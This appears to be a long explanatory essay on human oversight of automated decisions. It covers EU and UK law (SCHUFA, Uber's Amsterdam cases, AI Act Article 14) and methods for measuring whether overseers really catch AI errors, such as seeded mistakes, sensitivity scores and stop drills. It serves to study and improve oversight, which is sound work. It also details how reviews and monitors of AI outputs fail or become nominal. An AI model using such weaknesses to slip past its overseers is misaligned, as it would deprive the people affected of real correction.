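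The CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, draws strongly on the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the term broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The score also affected borrowers, since the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

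The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA arrived at it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, since the statute regulates how lenders use scores but not how agencies produce them.

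This is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. The bank had the formal right to decide, but the CJEU looked at what usually determined the outcome. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The CJEU might rule differently for a lender that could show it often approves applicants despite a low score.

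How often people follow a machine is also an ambiguous sign. Suppose 15 of the benefits software's 30 daily mistakes are among its 300 recommendations to refuse. A reviewer who found all 15 would still confirm 285 of the 300, or 95%. The present reviewer finds about one of the 15 and confirms more than 99%. If a court regarded 95% as "almost all cases", it would treat a perfect reviewer the same as one who hardly reads anything.

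The ruling may not apply to the benefits office, because part of its reasoning depended on there being three parties. An office that runs its own software makes both the recommendation and the decision, and can be asked to explain both. For such an office, the question is whether the reviewer takes a real part in the decision.

### Two employees in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed that question on 4 April 2023, in three cases that a group of London drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that software only flagged suspicious activity, and that the employees who then investigated had to follow internal protocols and consider facts beyond what the software provided. According to De Clercq, a law firm, two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, and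 the lower court accepted Uber's description as showing "meaningful human intervention".

The appeal judges wanted to know what the employees had actually done. For three of the four drivers, Uber did not explain how staff had influenced the decision, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the driver. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown that the work of its risk team in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court held that Uber had taken these three decisions by automated means alone, in breach of Article 22. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him or her before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

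Uber's written procedure gave two employees the authority to decide and told them to look beyond the software. The lower court accepted that description, but the appeal court required some sign that the employees had done the work. The appeal court's test is better, because the benefits office could write an equally impressive description of its reviewer's job.

An interview is reasonable evidence of epistemic access, since a driver may provide information the software lacks, just as a claimant may explain that she was in hospital. But a reviewer may have made up her mind before the interview, and one who phones nobody may still have studied the file thoroughly. Even a record of many interviews would not show whether the team cleared the right drivers.

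The same distinction affected who could demand an explanation. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but the court limited this right to decisions that Article 22 covers. Metikoš reports that where the right applies, a company must disclose the factors it considered and their weights at an aggregated level. In the Ola case, which involved matters such as a fraud probability score and ride allocation, drivers were entitled to enough information to understand the reasons for a decision, and trade secrets did not justify withholding everything.

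The driver whom Uber had interviewed also lost the claim to this information. Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and prefers the broader reading that Austria's regulator adopted in 2020. The EU's AI Act has since added a right to an explanation of many decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output.

In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling, and Eurofound, an EU agency, puts the penalties at €584,000. A separate complaint from French drivers led the Dutch data protection authority to fine Uber €824,990,000 over automated suspensions and deactivations, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

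The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber replied that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation, according to a news report carried by Euronext. The decision suggests that even a temporary measure can count under Article 22 if it stops someone from earning.

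### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR's test is whether a person took part in a particular decision. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Its list of high-risk uses includes judging whether someone is eligible for public benefits. Amendments made in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

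Article 14(1) requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must build these measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out, or do both.

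Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below compares each item with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it serves |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Epistemic access |
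| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Self-control, in part |
| (c) Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power |
| (e) Intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | Causal power |

This list is much fuller than "authority and competence", but it leaves out fitting intentions and sets no minimum time for a decision. Even if the benefits software came with a clear manual and a working override button, the reviewer would still have 48 seconds to decide.

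Item (b) names automation bias, which is unusual in a law. But it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, and the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that a warning may not change what people do. It also covers only excessive trust, although people sometimes reject good advice.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The exception can therefore cover cases like the wrongful arrest in Detroit, where a second check might matter most.

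Article 26 sets out the main duties of the deployer, which must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, and normally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A public body must describe its oversight measures in an impact assessment before first using the system.

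This division of duties can leave nobody clearly responsible for the reviewer's workload. If the supplier's instructions specified that a proper review takes 12 minutes, the office would breach them by allowing 48 seconds. But a supplier that sells its software by promising faster decisions has little reason to specify a review time. If the instructions give no review time, a claimant would have to argue that the "necessary support" includes enough time. That reading seems sensible, though no court has had the chance to adopt it.

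McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the overseer should be, how companies should meet the requirement or how authorities should enforce it. The Act does leave a great deal open, but companies that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

### Twelve wrong assumptions

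The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examined the assumptions behind such rules. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes twelve wrong assumptions about technology, people and how they work together. One is that a decision is not automated if a person supervises the system. The EDPS argues that the process is in effect automated when someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it advises the organisation to presume that the system decides by itself and to arrange oversight accordingly.

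Several of the others correspond to items in Article 14. The paper disputes the assumption that explanations always improve oversight. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A supplier could therefore help a reviewer interpret an output, as item (c) requires, and make her more likely to accept a bad one.

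Another assumption is that overseers have the authority to decide. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The EDPS illustrates the assumption about good intentions with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax and welfare records to find overpayments. Staff could in theory override its debt notices, but managers cared more about the number of notices than their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

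The paper defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. This standard is far more demanding than anything in the GDPR guidelines. The imaginary reviewer has authority and competence and reads every file, but her oversight is not meaningful by this definition because she corrects 18 decisions a day and spoils about 23.

The EDPS also calls for regular external audits of how much staff rely on the system and whether they have enough time. It presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations publish the results of tests of their overseers. None of this is binding, and the EDPS states that the paper is not intended to interpret the law.

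### Two British approaches

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. This is similar to the SCHUFA question of influence, but the Act sets no threshold. Ministers may also make regulations stating that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

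Whether human involvement counts as real matters less in Britain than in the EU, because the British Act generally permits automated decisions, provided that the organisation informs people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which would matter in a benefits office that handles medical certificates. An organisation that may automate openly has less reason to employ someone as a nominal decision-maker. But more people will reach a human only after an automated refusal, and only if they ask.

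The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires no human overseer while a car is driving itself. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must be capable of travelling safely and legally while nobody monitors it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" and protects them from prosecution for how the car drives itself. A government-authorised company is responsible for the vehicle's behaviour instead. The user keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

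The protection ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. Takeover times in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study varied so widely that a time limit based on the average would expose many users to blame. The Act requires enough time for the user to prepare, and the car must be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond.

The safety driver in Tempe would not have had this protection, because her job was to watch the road and intervene. But a company could not sell a car like hers in Britain as self-driving and then blame the owner for failing to watch. The Act removes one way of creating a moral crumple zone, though only for vehicles safe enough to drive without human oversight.

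### What an organisation has to prove

These rules call for very different kinds of evidence.

| Rule or standard | What counts as evidence | Must anyone show that overseers catch mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Amsterdam court applied it | Signs that someone took a real part in this decision | No |
| SCHUFA ruling | How strongly the outcome follows the score | No |
| AI Act | Suitable design, instructions and qualified staff | Not expressly |
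| UK data Act | Meaningful involvement, considering the role of profiling | No |
| UK vehicles Act | The car's safety with nobody monitoring it | No, as it needs no overseer while driving itself |
| EDPS paper | Better decisions, confirmed by audits | Yes, but it is not binding |

The AI Act comes closest to a binding duty to test oversight. Providers must collect data on how their systems perform in use to check whether they still comply with the Act's requirements, including Article 14. Depending on how strict it is, a regulator could expect a provider to find out whether reviewers in the field correct anything, or could accept proof that the override button works. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate its own compliance, and Uber lost because it could not show what its staff had done. But the organisation only has to show that someone was involved, not that their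 involvement improved the decision.

The laws also cover different kinds of overseer. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein distinguishes between overseers whom the law treats as final decision-makers, as operators of a system, and as inputs to a supply chain. Article 22 fits the first description and Article 14 mostly fits the second. Goldenfein argues that treating them all as one generic "human" hides how organisations use oversight rules to balance compliance, efficiency and liability. His claim that studies consistently find no improvement in performance from human oversight is too strong, because Vaccaro and colleagues found gains in 2024 where the person was better than the AI.

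Lawmakers have good reasons not to require overseers to achieve a particular score. Discretionary decisions may have no single right answer to mark a reviewer against, and a minimum detection rate would be subject to Goodhart's law like any other target. These arguments are much weaker against requiring an office to test its overseers and publish the results.

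## How can effective control be measured?

A manager cannot tell from the override rate alone whether the overrides helped, because that depends on which decisions were right. Many offices testing their overseers would still start with this rate, because their software already records it and nobody has to assess the decisions themselves.

### The override rate

Suppose the hurried reviewer in the benefits office, who has 48 seconds for each claim, catches 20% of the wrong recommendations and overturns 5% of the right ones. On an average day she does the following.

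| | She changes | She leaves alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Right recommendations | 28.5 | 541.5 | 570 |
| All recommendations | 34.5 | 565.5 | 600 |

She overrides 34.5 of 600 decisions a day, or 5.75%, but only about one in six of these overrides corrects a mistake. A manager who knows that the software is wrong 5% of the time might miss this, because she seems to object about as often as she should. The office sends out 52.5 wrong decisions a day, 24 that she misses and 28.5 that she introduces, compared with 30 if she signed everything.

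With *e*, *d* and *f* again standing for the software's error rate, her detection rate and her false override rate, her override rate is

*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Even a manager who knows *e* cannot work out both *d* and *f* from this one figure. A reviewer who changes 34.5 recommendations a day and catches *c* of the 30 mistakes leaves 64.5 − 2*c* wrong decisions, which ranges from 4.5 if she catches all 30 to 64.5 if she catches none.

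Changes in the rate are no easier to interpret. If the supplier cut the software's error rate from 5% to 1% and the reviewer carried on as before, her override rate would fall only from 5.75% to 5.15%, because most of her overrides were of correct outputs. If her override rate halved, the software might have improved, or she might have stopped reading. Override rates from real deployments are ambiguous in the same way.

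Researchers more often measure accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and 16 of them reported accuracy. The hurried reviewer's accuracy is 91.25%, compared with 95% for the software alone, so her net effect is a loss of 3.75 percentage points. An office should calculate this effect, but it can't tell from it whether she misses mistakes or objects too readily, and those faults need different remedies.

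### Separating ability from willingness to object

Signal detection theory can help estimate a reviewer's ability from her record. It separates how well she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones (her sensitivity) from how readily she objects (her response bias).

As before, the evidence against right and wrong recommendations follows two bell curves of the same shape, and she objects when it passes a threshold. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d prime". Her false override rate shows where her threshold lies on the first curve, and her detection rate shows where it lies on the second, so

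*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false override rate).

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has a share *p* of the curve below it. For the hurried reviewer,

*d*′ = *z*(0.20) − *z*(0.05) = −0.842 + 1.645 ≈ 0.80.

Suppose that a full review catches 80% of mistakes, with the same false override rate of 5%. Then

*d*′ = *z*(0.80) − *z*(0.05) = 0.842 + 1.645 ≈ 2.49.

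Someone who overrides at random scores 0.

At a false override rate of 5%, even the full reviews make the results worse. They miss 6 mistakes and overturn 28.5 correct decisions, leaving 34.5 wrong decisions a day. A manager who looked only at the net effect would conclude that the 120 hours of daily reading were wasted. The last column below shows the results if each reviewer required the amount of evidence that minimises total mistakes.

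| | *d*′ | Wrong decisions when she overturns 5% of right recommendations | Wrong decisions with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | | 30 | 30 |
| Hurried review | 0.80 | 52.5 | 30 |
| Full review | 2.49 | 34.5 | 19 |

The full reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and the office could cut the number of wrong decisions to 19 by asking them for stronger evidence before they object. The hurried reviewer needs more time with the file, because changing her standard of evidence would not help. Her best policy is almost never to object, which leaves the software's 30 mistakes uncorrected.

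The theory also explains why the detection rate can mislead when an office reports it alone. If a stern memo made the hurried reviewer more suspicious, so that she overturned 20% of the right recommendations instead of 5%, her detection rate would rise from 20% to about 48% with the same *d*′ of 0.80. The office could announce that its reviewers now caught more than twice as many mistakes, although they had become no better at recognising them and were overturning 114 correct recommendations a day.

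In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose signal detection theory as a general framework for human oversight. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. On this view, anyone testing a new screen or training course should check whether it improved people's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell errors from correct outputs, or only made them readier to report a problem.

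Unfairness is harder to score, as Langer and colleagues acknowledge, because the tester must first choose a standard of fairness. In the benefits office, one tester might call the software unfair if it refused two groups of claimants at different rates. Another might object only if it wrongly refused entitled people more often in one group than in the other. The two testers would mark the same overrides differently and could calculate very different values of *d*′ for the same reviewer.

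A low *d*′ also does not show what caused it. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which likewise treats monitoring as signal detection, lists several things that can stop a person from noticing a cue, including a badly designed interface, too little time to see it, poor training and lack of motivation. The measure also assumes that the two bell curves have the same spread, and it becomes infinite if a small test happens to record no false overrides. It averages over all kinds of mistake, so a reviewer who spots every missing date but no misapplied rules may get a middling score that does not describe their performance on either.

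### Did the software change her mind?

A reviewer who approves a wrong refusal may have read the file and reached the same wrong conclusion by herself, or she may have judged the claim correctly until she saw the recommendation. Detection rates count both cases the same way. Research on "appropriate reliance", which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, tries to distinguish them.

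In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) record what people decide before and after they see the AI's advice. They exclude every case in which the person's first answer matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgement. They calculate two ratios from the remaining cases.

- Relative AI reliance looks at cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the advice.
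- Relative self-reliance looks at cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also includes two older measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice, which is 100% minus the override rate. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements that end with the person adopting the advice. Neither depends on whether the advice was right.

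To compare them, suppose that a reviewer in the benefits office decides all 600 claims before seeing the software's recommendations, and that she is right 80% of the time whether or not the software is. She correctly decides 24 of the 30 claims that the software gets wrong, and keeps her answer in 18 of those 24. She wrongly decides 114 of the 570 claims that the software gets right, and switches to the software's answer in 104 of those 114. When the software agrees with her, she keeps her answer.

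| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 572 of 600 | 95% |
| Switch fraction | 110 of 138 | 80% |
| Relative AI reliance | 104 of 114 | 91% |
| Relative self-reliance | 18 of 24 | 75% |
| Detection rate | 18 of 30 | 60% |

The relative self-reliance of 75% overstates how well she works as a safeguard, because it excludes the 6 mistakes that she and the software both make. But the two-step record helps explain the 12 mistakes she lets through. She would have made 6 of them without the software, which suggests that she needs training in the rules. She made the other 6 because of the software's recommendations, so the office might look at how the screen presents them. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference between these two kinds of mistake also matters ethically.

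The researchers tested the measures on 200 people who had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones with advice from an AI. They chose the examples so that the advice was wrong half the time. Relative AI reliance was about 30% when people saw only the advice and 39% when the screen also highlighted the words behind it. Relative self-reliance was 72% without the highlighting and 69% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations seem to have made people readier to accept good advice without making them noticeably readier to accept bad advice, although the increase in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant. Final accuracy was 54% without explanations and 56% with them, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

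An organisation that employs people to catch mistakes would want to know how often they override wrong advice, which a single combined score can hide. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not an improvement or a clear difference.

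*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers another way to separate the two problems. It divides the benefit that people fail to get from advice into reliance loss, which comes from following the advice too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. The researchers applied this framework to an earlier experiment on explanations and found that reliance loss was already low and that the explanations had not significantly reduced either loss. They suggest that explanations should help people recognise the cases in which the AI is likely to fail, rather than adjust how much people trust it in general. This matches the earlier conclusion that a better threshold could not solve the hurried reviewer's problem.

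Recording a first answer takes a lot of time. In the benefits office it requires a full review of each claim, so one reviewer could do it for at most 40 claims a day. It also changes the task, because someone who must commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation works differently from someone who sees the claim and the recommendation together. The results would therefore describe normal practice only if the office made all its reviewers record a first answer.

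Researchers also have little to compare a score with. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers and 7 used a simulated AI. Few followed how people's reliance developed over time. Raees and Papangelis warn against using trust questionnaires instead, since people can express great trust in a system that merely agrees with them.

### How much of the outcome is hers?

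The measures described so far compare a reviewer's decisions with right answers. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose measuring only how much the human contributes to the outcome, which requires no right answers. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to someone, from causal responsibility, that person's actual influence on outcomes. They aim to expose jobs that carry large role responsibility but little causal responsibility.

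The measure uses Shannon's measure of uncertainty, called entropy. If *Z* is the final outcome and *Y* is the system's output, human responsibility is

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*),

the uncertainty left in the outcome once the system's output is known, divided by the outcome's total uncertainty. The result is 0 when the system's output completely determines the outcome, and 1 when it gives no information about the outcome at all.

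Half of the office's recommendations are to pay and half to refuse. If mistakes and overrides fall evenly on both, half of the final decisions are payments too, and the total uncertainty about any one claim is 1 bit. Someone who has seen the recommendation knows the final decision except for a 5.75% chance that the reviewer has changed it. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.0575 log₂ 0.0575 − 0.9425 log₂ 0.9425 ≈ 0.32 bits,

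so the hurried reviewer scores about 0.32. Other reviewers would score as follows.

| What the reviewer does | Override rate | Responsibility | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0% | 0 | 30 |
| Corrects all 30 mistakes and nothing else | 5% | 0.29 | 0 |
| Reviews in a hurry | 5.75% | 0.32 | 52.5 |
| Overturns 5.75% at random | 5.75% | 0.32 | 61 |
| Tosses a coin for every claim | 50% | 1 | 300 |
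| Reverses every recommendation | 100% | 0 | 570 |

The perfect reviewer scores slightly below the hurried one, who scores the same as a reviewer who decides at random. The measure therefore captures influence, not good judgement. A reviewer who reverses every output scores 0 because the outcome is still entirely predictable from the software's output.

Douer and Meyer, who don't present the measure as a test of judgement, applied it to a model of a weapon that classifies objects as targets. In the model, a human has independent evidence and the final say. When the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the human, a fully rational human had less than 20% of the responsibility for the outcome. At more than three times the human's sensitivity, the share was close to zero. The human still had the authority to decide, but it made sense to follow the more sensitive machine, as in Aghion and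 Tirole's model of real authority.

The share rose again if the human and the designers disagreed about which mistakes were worse. With a machine three times as sensitive, a large enough disagreement raised it from less than 10% to between 40% and 50%, because the human had reason to distrust recommendations based on someone else's priorities. A high share may therefore be a sign that the overseer's priorities conflict with those built into the system.

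Anyone who calculates the score from office records should check what *Y* includes. The general definition covers the system's inputs and everything it computed, as well as its final recommendation. Suppose the software displayed a confidence figure for each claim, and the reviewer reversed every recommendation below a certain figure without opening the file. Her responsibility might still be 0.32 if calculated from the recommendations alone, but it would be 0 if the confidence figures were included, because the software's output would then predict every override.

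The model also assumes that people and machines behave in a stable way. It leaves out time, so it can give the same score to a person who must approve each action and one who must interrupt an action before it takes effect, even if the second has only a moment to do so. The score is an average over many cases, so it cannot show who was responsible for refusing a particular claimant.

### What the set-up allows

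A reviewer might have no influence because she never objects, or because the system is built so that her objections would make no difference. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, by Maurice Chiodo and colleagues, addresses the second possibility by classifying arrangements according to what a human's answers could change. It uses oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is an idealised computer that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In the paper, the outside source is a person.

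A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different final outputs. Being able to stop the machine doesn't count towards this. The definition produces three classes, illustrated with software that plans a car journey.

| Class | What the person can change | Route planner | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Nothing, except by stopping the process | Offers one route to take or leave | A screen with a stop button |
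| Endpoint action | The final output, through one real query at the end | Offers several routes to choose from | A reviewer who approves or reverses each recommendation |
| Involved interaction | The course of the work, through repeated real queries | Asks about the trip, and may end by suggesting the train | A caseworker who adds facts, queries the result and has the software try again |

In mathematical terms, a machine in the first class computes a fixed function by itself. The second class is a many-one reduction, in which the machine turns the whole problem into one question and outputs the answer. The third is a Turing reduction, in which the machine may keep asking questions. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives people more chances to notice problems and apply their own values, but it also makes the process harder to predict and makes it harder to say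 afterwards who was responsible for what.

The classes describe what a person could do, not what she does, so the hurried reviewer is in the middle class even if she signs everything unread. The formal treatment also ignores human limits. For a computer, twenty yes-or-no questions in a fixed series are equivalent to one choice from a list of about a million options, but no person could use the list.

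It isn't always obvious which class applies. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* places the Uber car from the Tempe crash under trivial monitoring, since the driver could alter the software's decisions only by taking over. But a driver who takes the wheel also chooses where the car goes, so the classification depends on whether one is describing the software or the whole car. Similarly, the inspector in Manheim and Homewood's production line could be treated as part of the line or as outside it.

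Chiodo and colleagues warn that such classes are hard to verify in practice. An auditor can easily show that a system consults someone, but showing that the consultation matters is much harder. The system might ask the person questions it could answer itself, such as what 1 + 1 is, or ask for a real judgement and then ignore it.

To check this, the office could run past claims through a copy of its system twice, first with the reviewer's actual answers and then with the opposite ones. If her authority is real, every outcome should change. If a later step restores the software's recommendation in a third of the cases, only two thirds will change. This tests her causal power directly, but it doesn't test whether she knows enough to use it.

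### Planting mistakes

Measuring detection rates and *d*′ requires knowing which outputs are wrong, and in real work nobody knows this. In a seeded error test, the tester plants the errors and can therefore count how many the overseer catches.

Airport security is the usual model for measuring effective control. Software in the X-ray machine occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who flags it learns at once that the threat was artificial, and one who misses it gets a message about the miss. The airport can then measure each screener's detection rate during ordinary shifts, without anyone carrying a weapon through the checkpoint.

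The benefits office could plant six invented claims with wrong recommendations each day (1% of the normal load) and ensure that they triggered no letters or payments. After 17 working days it would have about 100 results. If the reviewer had caught 20, her true detection rate for such mistakes would probably lie between 13% and 29%. After only one week, the range would be too wide to be much use.

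The planted mistakes can also help to estimate how many real ones there are. Suppose that a second person gives a full review to the 34.5 genuine claims a day that the first reviewer overturns, and finds that 6 of the overrides were justified. If she catches 20% of planted mistakes, and real ones are about equally hard to find, the software must be making about

6 ÷ 0.20 = 30

mistakes a day. The second person's checks also show that she wrongly overturns 28.5 correct recommendations. The office would then have every number in the first table of this section for about seven hours of extra work a day, compared with 120 hours to review everything.

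The main weakness of testing reviewers with planted mistakes is the assumption that these are as hard to find as real ones. A reviewer might catch 90% of errors of form, such as missing dates, but only 10% of errors of substance, such as a misapplied rule. A test with equal numbers of each would give her a detection rate of 50%. If 27 of 30 real mistakes were errors of substance, she would catch an average of 5.4 of the 30, or 18%. Offices should therefore report results separately for each kind of mistake, and base the planted ones on errors that appeals or audits have already uncovered. Even so, no test can include kinds of mistake that nobody has discovered.

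In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used the method on people supervising an AI agent that writes code. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with the agent's help. In two of the tasks, the code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

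In the first round, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects. They then saw how their first three solutions had done, and in the second round they fixed 51%. The rate varied between tasks from 8% to 75%, so the score can depend largely on which mistakes the tester chooses. Stronger programmers did better, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

The study also suggests that some easier measures of control are misleading. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the silent defects they missed. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish successes from failures, and eye movements were unreliable. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time would have gone on the repair itself. They also spent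 a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so software that monitored typing might have scored the failures above the successes.

Testing can change what it measures. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small and the tasks were not identical, but the results suggest that an obvious failure makes people alert only briefly. A reviewer who has just received a message about a planted mistake may likewise be more alert for the next few files. Planted mistakes also make errors more common, and people find errors more easily when there are more of them. In the benefits office the effect would be slight, since six planted mistakes a day would raise the share of wrong recommendations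 only from 5% to about 6%. If the software were wrong 1% of the time, the same six would double the number of errors to find.

The same method can test other conditions for control. An office can plant mistakes late in the day, or after a long run of correct recommendations, to see whether reviewers stay attentive. To check their motives, it can plant pairs of files that are identical except for the claimant's name or nationality and compare how reviewers treat them. Reviewers should know that the office runs such tests, but not when. The office should also be wary of tying their pay to the results, because they would then learn to recognise planted mistakes rather than mistakes in general.

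The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that every high-risk use of AI in the EU should undergo a test of whether people can benefit from the system's good advice and ignore or correct its bad advice. It objects that the Act assumes suppliers have designed their systems so that human oversight is effective.

### Timing a stop

Staff who recognise a fault may still be unable to stop the system in time to prevent harm. A timed stop drill tests this by simulating a fault without warning the staff and recording how long they take to halt the system. The drill should use a copy of the system or a harmless fault, and an observer should confirm that the system has stopped.

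Response time should be measured from the first sign of trouble in the system's records, not from the alarm. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* reports that in the Tempe crash, Uber's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying her. The driver received her first alert 0.2 seconds before impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. A drill that measured only her response to the alert would have recorded a quick reaction but left out the 5.4 seconds between detection and alert.

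Timing each stage separately shows where the delay lies. Staff at the benefits office took 182 minutes to stop a bad update, but shutting down the software took only 2 of those minutes. A drill that began by telling them to shut it down would leave out the other 180 minutes.

Written procedures are a poor guide to how long people take to respond. When fire broke out at the cathedral of Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019, the alarm system told an employee on his third day in the job that there was a fire, but not exactly where. The plan was to send a guard to check, allowing six minutes for the climb to the attic. The guard went to the attic of the adjacent building by mistake, the employee tried to reach his manager, and more than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade. A realistic drill with a new employee might well have revealed the vague message and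 the confusing staircases, which the plan did not show.

The average drill time can hide important failures. If nine drills take 40 minutes each and a tenth takes four hours, the average is one hour, but an office with a two-hour intervention window has failed in one drill out of ten. The office should therefore report how often staff finished within the window. Even 20 successes in 20 drills would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

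Drills cannot fully reproduce the reluctance to stop a system when stopping it has consequences, because staff who realise they are in a drill know that nobody will blame them for a delayed payment. Observers can still learn something by counting how many people seek a manager's permission when they do not need it. Drills also cover only the faults their designers thought of, and they test a complete halt, which is of little use against 30 mistakes scattered among 600 claims.

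### Matching the measure to the condition

An office needs several of these measures because each tests a different requirement. The first four rows below list the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed.

| Condition for control | Measure that tests it | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Reversing the reviewer's answers in a copy of the system and counting the outcomes that change | Whether she knows when to use the power, or would dare to |
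| Epistemic access | Sensitivity (*d*′), from seeded errors and checks of her overrides | Kinds of mistake that nobody has discovered, and the reason for a low score |
| Self-control | Detection of seeded errors late in the day and after long runs of correct outputs | Lapses that the test prevents by keeping her alert |
| Fitting intentions | Paired files that differ only in who the claimant is | Motives that affect all claimants alike, such as fear of missing a quota |
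| Enough time to intervene | Share of unannounced stop drills that finish within the intervention window | Faults that nobody rehearsed, and the harm that stopping would do |
| Actual influence on outcomes | Douer and Meyer's responsibility score | Whether the influence does any good |
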